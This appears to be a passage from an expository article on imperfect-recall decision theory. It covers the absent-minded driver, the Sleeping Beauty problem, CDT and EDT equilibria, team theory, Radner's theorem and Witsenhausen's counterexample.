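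The test is still somewhat stricter than multiselves equilibrium. Under the plan "always stop", the decision maker doesn't expect to reach the last step, so it may change the choice there. After left, it would go on and have its later self pick L, so the plan fails. This assumes that the later self can guess the new plan from the surprise of having to act. Battigalli finds this more plausible for one person than for two, and notes that it also depends on the payoffs. The assumption is doubtful in the left-right problem, because the decision maker would have a similar reason to go on after right.

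Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accept Battigalli's concept for teams that lack information because they communicate badly. But they point out that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. In their example, an officer in the field sees the enemy and cannot describe its position to the artillery officer, but can send a message saying whether to open fire. Likewise, a person may be unable to memorise a long report but still remember what it implied they should do.

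An instruction can be much shorter than the information behind it. Identifying one of a thousand enemy positions takes about ten yes-or-no answers, while an order to fire or hold takes one. A short order is enough if the sender knows everything that matters to the choice. If only the artillery officer receiving the order can see whether friendly troops have entered the line of fire, the order must also cover that case. The order gets longer as the number of things the receiver might learn increases.

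In the left-right problem, the instruction also conveys the information, because a later self that receives the order "pick L" only after left can infer that chance picked left. With such orders, the decision maker can always go on and match, for a payoff of 3, but its last step then consists of two information sets instead of one. Battigalli's answer is that the model should include the message explicitly, which makes it a different decision problem. Piccione and Rubinstein's first paper also excludes external devices that help the decision maker track what it would otherwise forget, and an order sent only after left is hard to distinguish from such a device. Battigalli's restriction therefore seems right for the tree as drawn, although the officer example shows that this tree can be the wrong model of a real organisation.

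### Remembering a change of plan

Halpern and Pass reach a similar conclusion about changes of plan. Suppose the decision maker starts with the optimal plan, switches to "go on, then L" after left, and remembers the switch. It then picks L after left and R after right, earning 3 on average. No plan in the original problem can average that much, so remembering the switch has given it information it was supposed to have forgotten.

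They model such changes with a "reconsideration game", in which chance occasionally lets the decision maker rethink its plan and remember the new one. If this happens with probability ε just after chance has picked left or right, the best average payoff in the left-right problem is 2.5(1 − ε) + 3ε. After left, the decision maker stops if it cannot reconsider and continues if it can. These choices do not conflict because they belong to different information sets.

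Halpern and Pass also revise sequential equilibrium for players who commit to a plan before the game. Under the usual definition, the left-right problem has no equilibrium, because the decision maker can change the choice at the last step after left and again after right. Their first revision lets a player who reconsiders at an information set change later choices only at information sets whose points all come after it. Because the last step can also follow right, the decision maker can't change the choice there after left. The optimal plan is then an equilibrium, but so is the plan worth 2.

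Halpern and Pass's final definition also allows changes that start from several information sets together. Every path to the last step passes through "left" or "right", so a change that starts from both sets can cover all three choices. Such a change can turn the plan worth 2 into the optimal plan, so the plan worth 2 no longer meets the definition. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and that each one is also a Nash equilibrium, which makes it an optimal plan when there is a single decision maker. The definition achieves this by restoring the unified agent's view of the whole problem.

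| Plan | Payoff | Multiselves equilibrium | Time consistent | Constrained time consistent | Revised sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop after left, go on after right, pick R** | 2.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Go on after left, stop after right, pick L** | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Always stop; would pick L with probability 2/3** | 1.5 | Yes | No | No | No |

Committing to a plan helps only if the decision maker remembers it. Suppose stopping after right yields 2 instead of 1. Two plans are then optimal, one ending in L and the other in R, and each yields 2.5. A decision maker who has forgotten which one it chose cannot work out the right last step by solving the problem again. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might then stop both times, which here yields 2.

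### Choosing to forget

A unified agent facing only chance has no reason to forget, but forgetting can benefit the agent when others respond to what it will remember. Schlegel and Sun (2025) model this in *Conditional Recall* with an imaginary pill that merges some of a player's later information sets. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see the player take it.

In one of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, at an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then charges 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 again if not. Customers foresee this, so only those with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. They buy on both days, and those with values between 0.3 and 0.6 buy only on the second,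 so the expected revenue is 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days. Forgetting replaces a promise not to raise the price, which the shopkeeper would want to break on the second day.

Schlegel and Sun argue that AI agents, unlike people, could prove that they have forgotten something. An agent could run inside a trusted execution environment, which is sealed hardware that lets outsiders check which program it runs. The program could delete what it learned once a negotiation ends, although attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware. This could help with selling information, which buyers want to inspect before paying but have no need to pay for once they have seen it. A buyer's agent could inspect a document, report only whether to buy it, and delete it if the parties reach no deal.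 The recommendation would still reveal something, but much less than the document would.

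## Identical copies that cannot tell which step they are at

In the left-right problem, the decision maker forgot what it had seen but always knew which step it was taking. An absentminded decision maker may not know even that, because it can meet the same information set twice in one run. Its plan has to use the same rule on both visits, so the two sub-agents are in effect identical copies. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that its developers test in simulation before it acts in the real world. The agent doesn't know what it did in the test, and if the two settings look alike, it can't tell which one it is in.

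Such a decision maker may want to abandon its optimal plan, depending on what one copy's change of mind implies for the other. Theorists disagree about what it implies.

### The drive home

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. Taking the second motorway exit gets him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

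Without randomness he has two plans. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so neither gets him home. But he can also continue with some probability *p*, making a fresh draw at each exit. His expected payoff is then

*U*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit yields 1.25, which is nearly as good.

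Randomness never helps a single decision maker who isn't absentminded, but here two identical copies can only act differently by randomising. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the practical example of a program that recommends content on many phones and has no contact with its developers for a day. If the program doesn't randomise, every phone shows the same content and the developers learn very little.

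### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver sets out with the best plan, *p* = 2/3, and reaches an exit. If he made the trip many times, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of five arrivals would be at the first exit. In general, the probability he assigns to being at the first exit is 1/(1 + *p*), which here is 3/5.

Now he reconsiders. Suppose he can choose a new probability *q* of continuing, both at this exit and at any later one. At the first exit he faces the original problem, worth 4*q* − 3*q*². At the second he gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing, an average of 4 − 3*q*. So he expects

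3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*).

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 under the original plan. He therefore wants to exit more often than he planned, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. Yet if he had planned to use *q* = 1/3 from the start, his expected payoff would have been only 1.

A plan is time-consistent only if a driver who reviews it in this way finds that the best new probability of continuing is the same as the old one. For a driver who has been continuing with probability *p*, the best new probability is (4 − 3*p*)/6, which equals *p* only at 4/9. The only time-consistent plan is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, less than that of the coin toss.

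The conflict is even sharper without randomness. A driver who plans to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he expects 2 from exiting now and 1 from continuing. But if he exits now for this reason, he would have done the same at the first exit. He must therefore still be at the first exit, where exiting yields 0.

The driver's valuation of the trip also changes. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that in the bar he would accept 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse the same offer because he values the trip there at 1.6. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the valuation changes but argues that this change gives the driver no real reason to abandon his plan.

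### What the other copy will do

The calculation that led to 5/9 assumed that the driver's choice now also settles what he does at a later exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider the opposite assumption, that his "twin-self" at the other exit will continue with probability 2/3 whatever he does now. His two options are then worth

exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5,

continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

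They are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan modified multiself consistent if it passes this test at every information set it reaches. Every action the plan might take there must be at least as good as any other, assuming that the decision maker follows the plan on all other visits, including other visits to the same information set. They prove that every optimal plan passes. Lambert and colleagues later extended the idea to games with several players and proved that an equilibrium of this kind always exists.

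*Games and Economic Behavior* published several replies alongside the original paper in 1997. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry called the example provocative but denied that it contained a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, but he knows that the same reasoning would apply at the other exit. These two points lead to *p* = 2/3. If a problem has several solutions of this kind, he can choose among them only before he sets out, because he cannot coordinate at the exits.

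Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that a well-formulated problem should never put two points on the same path into one information set. He replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom is equally likely to come first. If they continue with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected payoff is

½[4*p*(1 − *q*) + *pq*] + ½[4*q*(1 − *p*) + *pq*] = 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*.

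The first agent is indifferent when *q* = 2/3, and the second when *p* = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy is the driver's optimal plan. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. If the one who continues comes first, they get home and receive 4. Otherwise they receive 0, so the average is 2, which is more than the original driver can average with any plan.

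In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein use this equilibrium to argue against Gilboa's model, which they think matches neither the physical situation nor the way anyone would think about it. The extra payoff does require a signal that differs between the two exits, which the driver lacks. If he wore a red hat at one exit and a blue hat at the other, in random order, he could exit only when wearing red and earn 2 on average. The hats wouldn't tell him which exit he was at, but they would allow the copies to act differently.

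Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tried to reconcile some of these arguments. According to Lambert and colleagues, he showed that Gilboa agrees in substance with Aumann and colleagues, although one side describes two agents and the other a single driver. He also described the approach in which the driver expects to follow his newly chosen rule at later exits, which leads to 5/9, and rejected the idea that only one way of modeling a forgetful agent's perceptions is correct.

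Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with him. Aumann and colleagues had said that it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for a driver at one exit to control his action at another. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it seems just as mysterious for him to treat his change of mind as a one-off when he knows that identical circumstances may arise again. They were also sceptical of Halpern's proposal that a driver who reconsiders should assume that he is at the first exit. Perhaps he can infer from his wish to change the plan that he hasn't had the chance to do so before, but then he should also be able to infer something from his willingness to keep it.

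They also imagined a driver who uses a computer program to calculate his rational choice at each exit. The program then offers to replace itself with one that continues with a fixed probability *p*\* from then on. A rational driver should presumably always decline. But if the program recommends the optimal plan, and he believes he declined any earlier offer, he can expect a higher payoff by accepting for some values of *p*\*. Exiting with probability 5/9 is the only recommendation that passes this test, though they add that it is easy to construct other tests that it fails. Their original paper still treats commitment to the optimal plan as the normative rule, so the dispute is mainly about what a driver who has not committed himself can control at the exit.

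### CDT and EDT equilibrium

Later authors connect the dispute to two general theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an option by what it would cause, so a copy that changes its choice assumes that the other copies keep theirs. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an option by what one should expect given that one chooses it, so the copy takes its choice as evidence that the others make the same change.

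In a CDT equilibrium, no one-off change at a single decision point promises an improvement, with every other point held fixed. The chooser doesn't know which point it is at, so it weights each point *h* in the information set *I* by the probability of reaching it. The value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h*) *U*(*b* | *h*, *a*),

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of reaching *h* under the plan *b*, and *U*(*b* | *h*, *a*) is the expected payoff from taking *a* once at *h* and then returning to *b*. Every action that the plan uses at *I* must have the highest value. For the driver, exiting has value 4*p* and continuing has value (4 − 3*p*) + *p* = 4 − 2*p*. These are equal only at *p* = 2/3, so his optimal plan is also his only CDT equilibrium.

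In an EDT equilibrium, no change at one information set promises an improvement when it applies every time the decision maker meets that set. The condition is

*U*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b* with the choice at *I* changed to *α*),

for every information set *I* and every possible choice *α*, including randomised ones. The driver has only one information set, so this compares his plan with every other plan he could have made. The only EDT equilibrium is therefore the optimal plan, again with *p* = 2/3.

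The argument for 5/9 fits neither definition. In it, a new choice applies at later exits but not earlier ones, because the belief of 3/5 still comes from the old plan. An evidential reasoner would conclude that if he is now more inclined to exit, he was also more inclined to exit before, so he is less likely to have reached the second exit.

Without absentmindedness, the two concepts coincide.

### Thirding and halving

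The two theories also call for different beliefs about where the chooser is. These beliefs are named after answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions one in three wakings follows heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew in advance that she would wake.

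The driver arrived at 3/5 by thirding, which means counting visits. A halfer instead keeps each run's original probability and divides it equally among the visits in that run. With *p* = 2/3, the driver takes the first exit on a third of his runs and reaches both exits on the other two thirds, so a halfer believes that he is at the first exit with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules for general decision problems and did not choose between them.

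CDT works with thirding because a chooser who changes the choice at only one visit has two chances to gain in a run with two visits, so that run should count twice. EDT works with halving because a single change covers both visits and the run yields only one payoff, so it should count once. The formal version of halving, generalised double halving, assigns probabilities to whole runs rather than to positions within them. Every trip reaches an exit, so the driver's expected payoff at the exit is the same 4*p* − 3*p*² that he calculated in the bar.

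The other two combinations miss the optimum:

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | *p* = 2/3 | *p* ≈ 0.74 |
| **EDT** | *p* ≈ 0.53 | *p* = 2/3 |

Combining EDT with thirding means maximising (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which gives trips that reach both exits twice the weight of trips that end at the first. The story *The absent-minded variations* removes this distortion by having anyone who leaves at the first exit wake up in an additional room, where nothing they do matters. Every trip then contains exactly two visits, so all trips count equally and the best value of *p* returns to 2/3.

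The same double counting arises with bets. Suppose Beauty can accept a bet each time she wakes, gaining $1.10 if the coin landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails. Piccione and Rubinstein use an equivalent bet to show how halving can go wrong. A halfer who considers only the present bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so on average she loses 45 cents. A halfer who uses EDT would refuse, because she would expect that if she accepts now, she accepts on both wakings after tails.

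Thirders who use EDT have the opposite problem. Suppose Beauty loses $3 after heads and gains $1 at each of the two wakings after tails. She would calculate ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 2 and expect to gain 33 cents, but on average the bet costs her 50 cents. In 2010 the philosopher Briggs used bets like this to argue that thirding belongs with CDT and halving with EDT.

A bet can also become favourable without any new information about the world. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry consider a passenger with no control over the car, which continues with probability one half at each exit. At each exit he can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the trip the chance of this is 1/4, so a single ticket is a bad deal. But at an exit, a thirder puts the chance at ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = ⅓ and buys. Always buying earns $5 per trip on average, because the passenger holds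 two tickets whenever he wins. Aumann, Hart and Perry insist that this has nothing to do with the driver's supposed paradox, since the plan that is best before the trip is still best during it.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the driver's paradox depends on thirding and disappears for halfers. Piccione and Rubinstein had said that it arises with either belief. Under their assumption that the new choice covers only the present and later exits, a halfer with the optimal plan would want to change *p* from 2/3 to 5/12. A halfer has no reason to change *p* only if his choice is also evidence about what he did at the exit he may already have passed. In 2015, Schwarz examined all four combinations of beliefs and decision theories.

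Some philosophers think it is backward to match beliefs to a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that gains $60 after heads and loses a total of $80 after tails. A halfer who uses EDT expects to lose $10 and sensibly refuses. The post still rejects her reasoning, because EDT measures how good the news of her choice would be, while a rational choice should depend on what it causes. What Beauty should believe is also unsettled. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams before the experimenters wake her. Her credence in heads is 1/2 while she dreams, and he argues that learning she has been woken today should lower it.

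Even the right combination can lead to a guaranteed loss. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) constructed bets that exploit users of EDT, whether halfers or thirders, in a variant of the problem. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer later found that both matching combinations can lead to a guaranteed loss, but only in problems with several equilibria. This can happen in the original two-button problem if every payoff is reduced by 2. Pressing A twice then yields 0, pressing B twice yields −1, and pressing different buttons yields −2. Sub-agents who expect each other to press B will press B and lose 1, although they would have lost nothing if both had pressed A.

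### Choosing a rule from the start

An agent using updateless decision theory does not need to work out which exit it is at. It chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff as judged from the start, and follows that rule without revising the judgement when it reaches an exit. In a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai models the driver as a program that receives a random input at each exit. The best program exits on one third of its possible inputs.

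Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't simply tell the driver to remember or recalculate this plan. Their condition is more complicated, and in some problems it also accepts inferior plans. If the driver cannot randomize, it accepts no plan, because he would rather exit now if the plan is always to continue, and continue now if the plan is always to exit. The unified agent would choose always to continue, which yields 1, over always exiting, which yields 0.

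Commenters on the post were less satisfied with the updateless answer because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. That probability seems meaningful, since the driver needs it if someone offers him a side bet on where he is. Aumann and colleagues agree that the driver should make the best plan before he leaves, but they also want to explain why following it is still rational at the exit.

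If the copies recalculate the plan, they must also reach the same answer when two plans are equally good. Identical copies will do so if they run the same calculation on the same information and break ties in the same way.

### Two copies and two buttons

The driver's problem can't separate CDT from EDT equilibrium, because both lead to *p* = 2/3. The two-button payoffs can, if two identical copies each press a button and neither knows which copy it is. Both use the same probability *p* of pressing A, so the expected payoff is

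*U*(*p*) = 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Suppose both copies press B, so *p* = 0 and the payoff is 1. Under CDT, a copy considering a switch to A assumes the other will still press B, so it stays with B, as in the original problem. Under EDT, the copy assumes the other would switch too, which would raise the payoff to 2.

| Shared probability of A | Payoff | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
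| **0** | 1 | Yes | No |
| **1/3** | 2/3 | Yes | No |
| **1** | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The randomised equilibrium from the original problem, *p* = 1/3, also passes the CDT test, even though it gives the lowest payoff of any shared probability.

EDT rules out the bad plans here only because both copies are in the same information set. If each copy knows whether it is making the first or second press, the problem is the original one, and pressing B twice passes both tests, so it is again an inferior EDT equilibrium. The driver, however, would get home every time if he knew whether he was at the first or second intersection.

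For a single decision maker, every optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first claim holds for the same reason as without absentmindedness, because a change that applies on every visit produces another plan that the unified agent could have picked. For the second, suppose a plan fails the CDT test, so that a one-off switch to some action would raise the expected payoff. Making that action slightly more likely on every visit would then raise it too, because the chance of switching twice in the same run is negligible when the change is small enough. The plan therefore also fails the EDT test.

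For the driver, the CDT value of continuing minus that of exiting is (4 − 2*p*) − 4*p* = 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of *U*(*p*). *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves the general result and credits the ordering of the three concepts to Oesterheld and Conitzer. The CDT test checks only the slope, so it can miss an improvement that requires a larger change, or one that starts from a flat point such as *p* = 1/3.

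Tewolde and colleagues give an example with three identical exits, in which leaving at the third yields 6 and every other ending yields 0. "Always exit" is a CDT equilibrium because continuing once would only take the driver to the second exit, where he would leave with nothing. It fails the EDT test because continuing with probability one half at each exit yields 6 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.75 on average. The test has to include randomised changes because always continuing, the only other deterministic strategy, also yields 0. Finding an EDT equilibrium is generally harder than finding a CDT equilibrium.

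### Teams that share one rule

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study teams whose members have interchangeable roles, use the same rule and receive the same payoff. Researchers had known since the 1970s that the best joint plan of a team with a common payoff is a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues show that a shared rule is a Nash equilibrium even if it is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change made by all members together improves it.

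A shared rule is not locally optimal if one of *n* members could gain *g* by switching to another rule while the rest kept the shared one. Suppose every member uses the other rule with a small probability *δ*. The chance that exactly one member does so is about *nδ*, and the chance that two or more do is of order *δ*², so the payoff rises by about *nδg*.

The result matters for machine learning because gradient methods improve a rule through many small changes and often stop at a local optimum. The "global" in the paper's title means only that no single member can gain by any change, however large, so the team may still have a better rule. With the two-button payoffs, *p* = 0 is a local optimum because copies that each press A with a small probability mismatch much more often than they both press A. If training starts with *p* below 1/3, small improvements lead to both copies pressing B,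 where neither can do better by changing alone.

Emmons and colleagues also identify broad classes of games in which a randomised local optimum is unstable if several members change their rules in different ways. For example, suppose two copies receive 1 for pressing different buttons and 0 for pressing the same one. The best shared probability is one half, which yields 1/2, and neither copy can improve on it alone. But if one raises its probability of pressing A by *ε* and the other lowers its own by *ε*, the payoff becomes

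(½ + *ε*)² + (½ − *ε*)² = ½ + 2*ε*².

Both copies gain from any such difference between their rules, and the payoff reaches 1 when one always presses A and the other always presses B. Copies cannot reach that payoff if they have to share a rule. They can if they start with slightly different rules and learn separately, because each small difference gives both of them a reason to make their rules more different.

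## Sub-agents that see different things

Identical copies have the same information, which makes it hard for them to act differently. In most organisations, the difficulty is that people have different information and each has to act without knowing what the others know. For example, a sales manager knows the orders and a factory manager knows the machines. Team theory, which the economist Jacob Marschak introduced in 1955, is the study of such groups. Roy Radner proved its central theorem in 1962, and the two published a book on the subject in 1972.

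The members of a team share one payoff. Each receives its own signal and follows a decision rule, which gives an action for every signal it might receive. The members choose these rules in advance and cannot talk afterwards. Team theorists call the rules person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the shared payoff by changing its own rule alone. Such rules form a multiselves equilibrium, with each possible signal as an information set.

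A team can do worse than a single person for two reasons. Its members may settle on rules that are not the best available, as in the two-button problem. Even the best rules may also do worse than one person could with all the signals.

### Two members, two signals

Suppose the first member observes a number *x*₁ and the second a number *x*₂. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their sum *t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ determines how much it is worth to act. The members choose *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the payoff is

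2*t*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − *a*₁*a*₂.

The last term is a penalty when both members push in the same direction.

A unified agent that sees both signals knows *t*. It maximizes the payoff by setting the derivatives with respect to *a*₁ and *a*₂ to zero, which gives 2*t* = 2*a*₁ + *a*₂ and 2*t* = 2*a*₂ + *a*₁, so both actions equal 2*t*/3. The payoff is then 4*t*²/3, which averages 8/3 because *t*² averages 2.

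When the members are separate, the first sees only *x*₁, so its best estimate of *t* is *x*₁. The second member's action does not depend on *x*₁, so its expected value given *x*₁ is its average, *m*₂. The first member's best reply solves 2*x*₁ = 2*a*₁ + *m*₂. Averaging this over *x*₁ gives *m*₁ = −*m*₂/2, and likewise *m*₂ = −*m*₁/2, so both averages are 0. The only person-by-person optimal rules are then *a*₁ = *x*₁ and *a*₂ = *x*₂, and the average payoff is 2.

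Each member now gives its own signal a weight of 1, while the unified agent gives each signal a weight of 2/3 in each action. The members would do worse if they copied the unified agent's formula and put their own estimates of *t* into it. They would choose *x*₁/1.5 and *x*₂/1.5, for an average of 16/9, or about 1.78. These responses are too weak because the formula is meant for an agent whose two actions both respond to *x*₁. If the second member cannot respond to *x*₁, the first should respond more strongly.

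Each signal contributes separately to the average payoff, adding 4/3 if both members see it and 1 if only one does. If the first member could tell the second what it saw but heard nothing back, the average would rise from 2 to 7/3, halfway to the unified agent's 8/3.

### Radner's theorem

In this team, checking one member at a time is enough to find the best rules. Radner's theorem explains why. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give a modern version for losses. For payoffs, its main conditions are:

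- The team is static, which means that no member's action affects what another member sees.
- The payoff is a smooth and concave function of all the actions together. Concave means that averaging two sets of actions yields at least the average of their payoffs.
- The expected payoff has an upper limit.

Under these conditions and a further technical one, person-by-person optimal rules are optimal for the whole team. If the payoff is strictly concave, no other rules do as well. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) explains that Radner's technical condition was too restrictive for some applications and that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed it.

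The proof compares person-by-person optimal rules *γ* with any rival rules *δ*. Suppose every member *i* follows the blend (1 − *s*)*γ*ᵢ + *sδ*ᵢ, and let *J*(*s*) be the expected payoff as *s* goes from 0 to 1. Because the team is static, the signals do not depend on *s*, so *J* is an average of concave functions and is therefore concave. Because the payoff is smooth, the slope of *J* at *s* = 0 is the sum of the slopes from changing each member's rule alone. None of these slopes is positive, since no member can gain alone. *J* therefore does not rise at *s* = 0, and since it is concave, it never rises later. So *J*(1) ≤ *J*(0), which means the rival rules are no better than *γ*.

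The quadratic team meets the conditions, but a stronger penalty would violate them. If the last term is −3*a*₁*a*₂ instead of −*a*₁*a*₂, the rules *a*₁ = *x*₁ and *a*₂ = *x*₂ are still person-by-person optimal and still yield 2. But the members could ignore their signals and choose *a*₁ = *M* and *a*₂ = −*M*, which yields *M*² on average and can be made as large as they like by increasing *M*. Neither member gains by moving toward this alone, because adding *M* to its own action while the other keeps its rule lowers the average payoff by *M*².

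Smoothness matters too, because a kink in the payoff can leave sub-agents at a poor joint choice that neither can improve alone. Suppose two workers each choose an effort between 0 and 1, and the payoff is three times the smaller effort minus the sum of both. This payoff is concave but has a kink where the efforts are equal. If both choose 0, a worker who tries harder alone lowers the payoff, although full effort from both would raise it from 0 to 1.

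The two-button problem is static, and its expected payoff is smooth and bounded but not concave. If both sub-agents press A with the same probability, the expected payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 and then rises to 2 as that probability goes from 0 to 1. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that person-by-person rules can in general be arbitrarily worse than the best ones.

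With quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals, the theorem also shows what the best rules look like. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recalls Radner's finding that some linear rules are then optimal. If the others use linear rules, a member's best estimate of what they will do is linear in its own signal, and so is its best reply. For example, if the two signals in the quadratic team are normal and have a correlation of *ρ*, each member's weight on its own signal is

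*w* = (1 + *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*/2).

With *ρ* = 1/2, the weight is 1.2 and the team earns 3.6, compared with 4 for a unified agent. With *ρ* = 1, both members see the same thing, so the team earns as much as a unified agent.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear rules can be far from optimal if one member's action changes what another sees. His example has two controllers who try to bring a number, the state, to zero. The state starts at *x*₀, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The first controller sees *x*₀ exactly and adds *u*₁, which gives *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. The second sees *x*₁ plus normal noise with variance 1, and subtracts *u*₂, which leaves *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂. The team wants to minimise the average of

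*k*²*u*₁² + *x*₂².

The first controller knows the state but is penalized for changing it, while the second can change it without penalty but cannot see it clearly. Researchers usually study the case *k* = 0.2 and *σ* = 5.

A linear rule for the first controller multiplies the state by some factor *c*. If the second controller replies as well as it can, the average cost is

(1 − *c*)² + 25*c*² / (1 + 25*c*²).

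Doing nothing (*c* = 1) gives a cost of 0.9615, and cancelling the state completely (*c* = 0) gives a cost of 1. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that the best linear rules have a cost of exactly 0.96. Two values of *c* achieve this, about 0.958 and about 0.042, so the first controller can either leave the state almost unchanged or remove almost all of it.

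The first controller does much better by moving the state to 4 if it is positive and to −4 if it is negative. The average cost of this move is 0.363. The second controller then only has to tell 4 from −4, and noise causes it to choose wrongly about three times in 100,000. The first controller's action also works as a signal, which Zhu and Başar describe as encoding the state so that the second controller can estimate it more accurately.

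More levels reduce the cost further because the first controller has less far to move the state, but the levels must stay far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish them. The best rules so far look like staircases with slightly sloped steps. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reports a cost of 0.166925. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports 0.166897 and credits the record to an earlier algorithm from *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample* (Tseng and Tang, 2017).

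| First controller's rule | Average cost |
|---|---|
| **Cancel the state** | 1 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.9615 |
| **Best linear rule** | 0.96 |
| **Witsenhausen's two levels, 5 and −5** | 0.4043 |
| **Best two levels** | 0.3648 |
| **Best known staircase** | 0.1669 |

For any given *x*₀, the cost is convex in the two actions, as Radner's theorem requires. But the team is not static, because changing the first controller's rule also changes the second controller's signal. Blending two sets of rules therefore no longer blends their actions, so the theorem's proof fails.

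The best linear rules are also person-by-person optimal, so neither controller can lower the cost by changing only its own rule, even to a nonlinear one. If the first controller's rule is linear, the state and the noise are both normal, so the second's best reply is linear. If the second controller subtracts *b* times its signal, the first minimises *k*²(*x*₁ − *x*₀)² + (1 − *b*)²*x*₁², so its best *x*₁ is also a fixed multiple of *x*₀. Controllers who start with these rules and take turns improving them will therefore stay at a cost of 0.96, almost six times the lowest known.

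Tseng and Tang's algorithm has a similar problem. It first improves the action at each observation separately, but this tends to produce ragged, "noisy" rules. At each observation, it therefore also tries the actions that the rule already takes at nearby observations. This lets an observation near the edge of one step move to the next step.

### How far the counterexample reaches

Some of the gap depends on the chosen numbers. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, have now worked out exactly when linear rules are optimal. If *σ* is at most 1/2, they always are. For larger *σ*, they are optimal if *k* is at least

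(2 − *q*)√(1 − *q*²),

where *q* is the number between 0 and 1 that solves *σ*²*q*(2 − *q*)(1 + *q*)² = 1. With *σ* = 5, the threshold is about 1.98. The standard value of *k* is 0.2, so the first controller's moves would have to become almost a hundred times as expensive before signalling stopped being worthwhile.

Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, no optimal rule for the first controller has a simple formula. Under an optimal rule, the ratio *x*₁/*x*₀ keeps fluctuating however large *x*₀ gets, but under any staircase rule with finitely many steps it approaches a limit. The known staircases are therefore only approximations, and the result does not establish how close to the optimal cost such approximations can get.

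John Doyle questioned whether the example is relevant to real control problems, partly because its controllers have no separate channel for communicating. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, answer that the main difficulty remains even with such a channel. They also find that rules with discrete levels can still beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor in versions with bounded noise or an adversary in place of chance.

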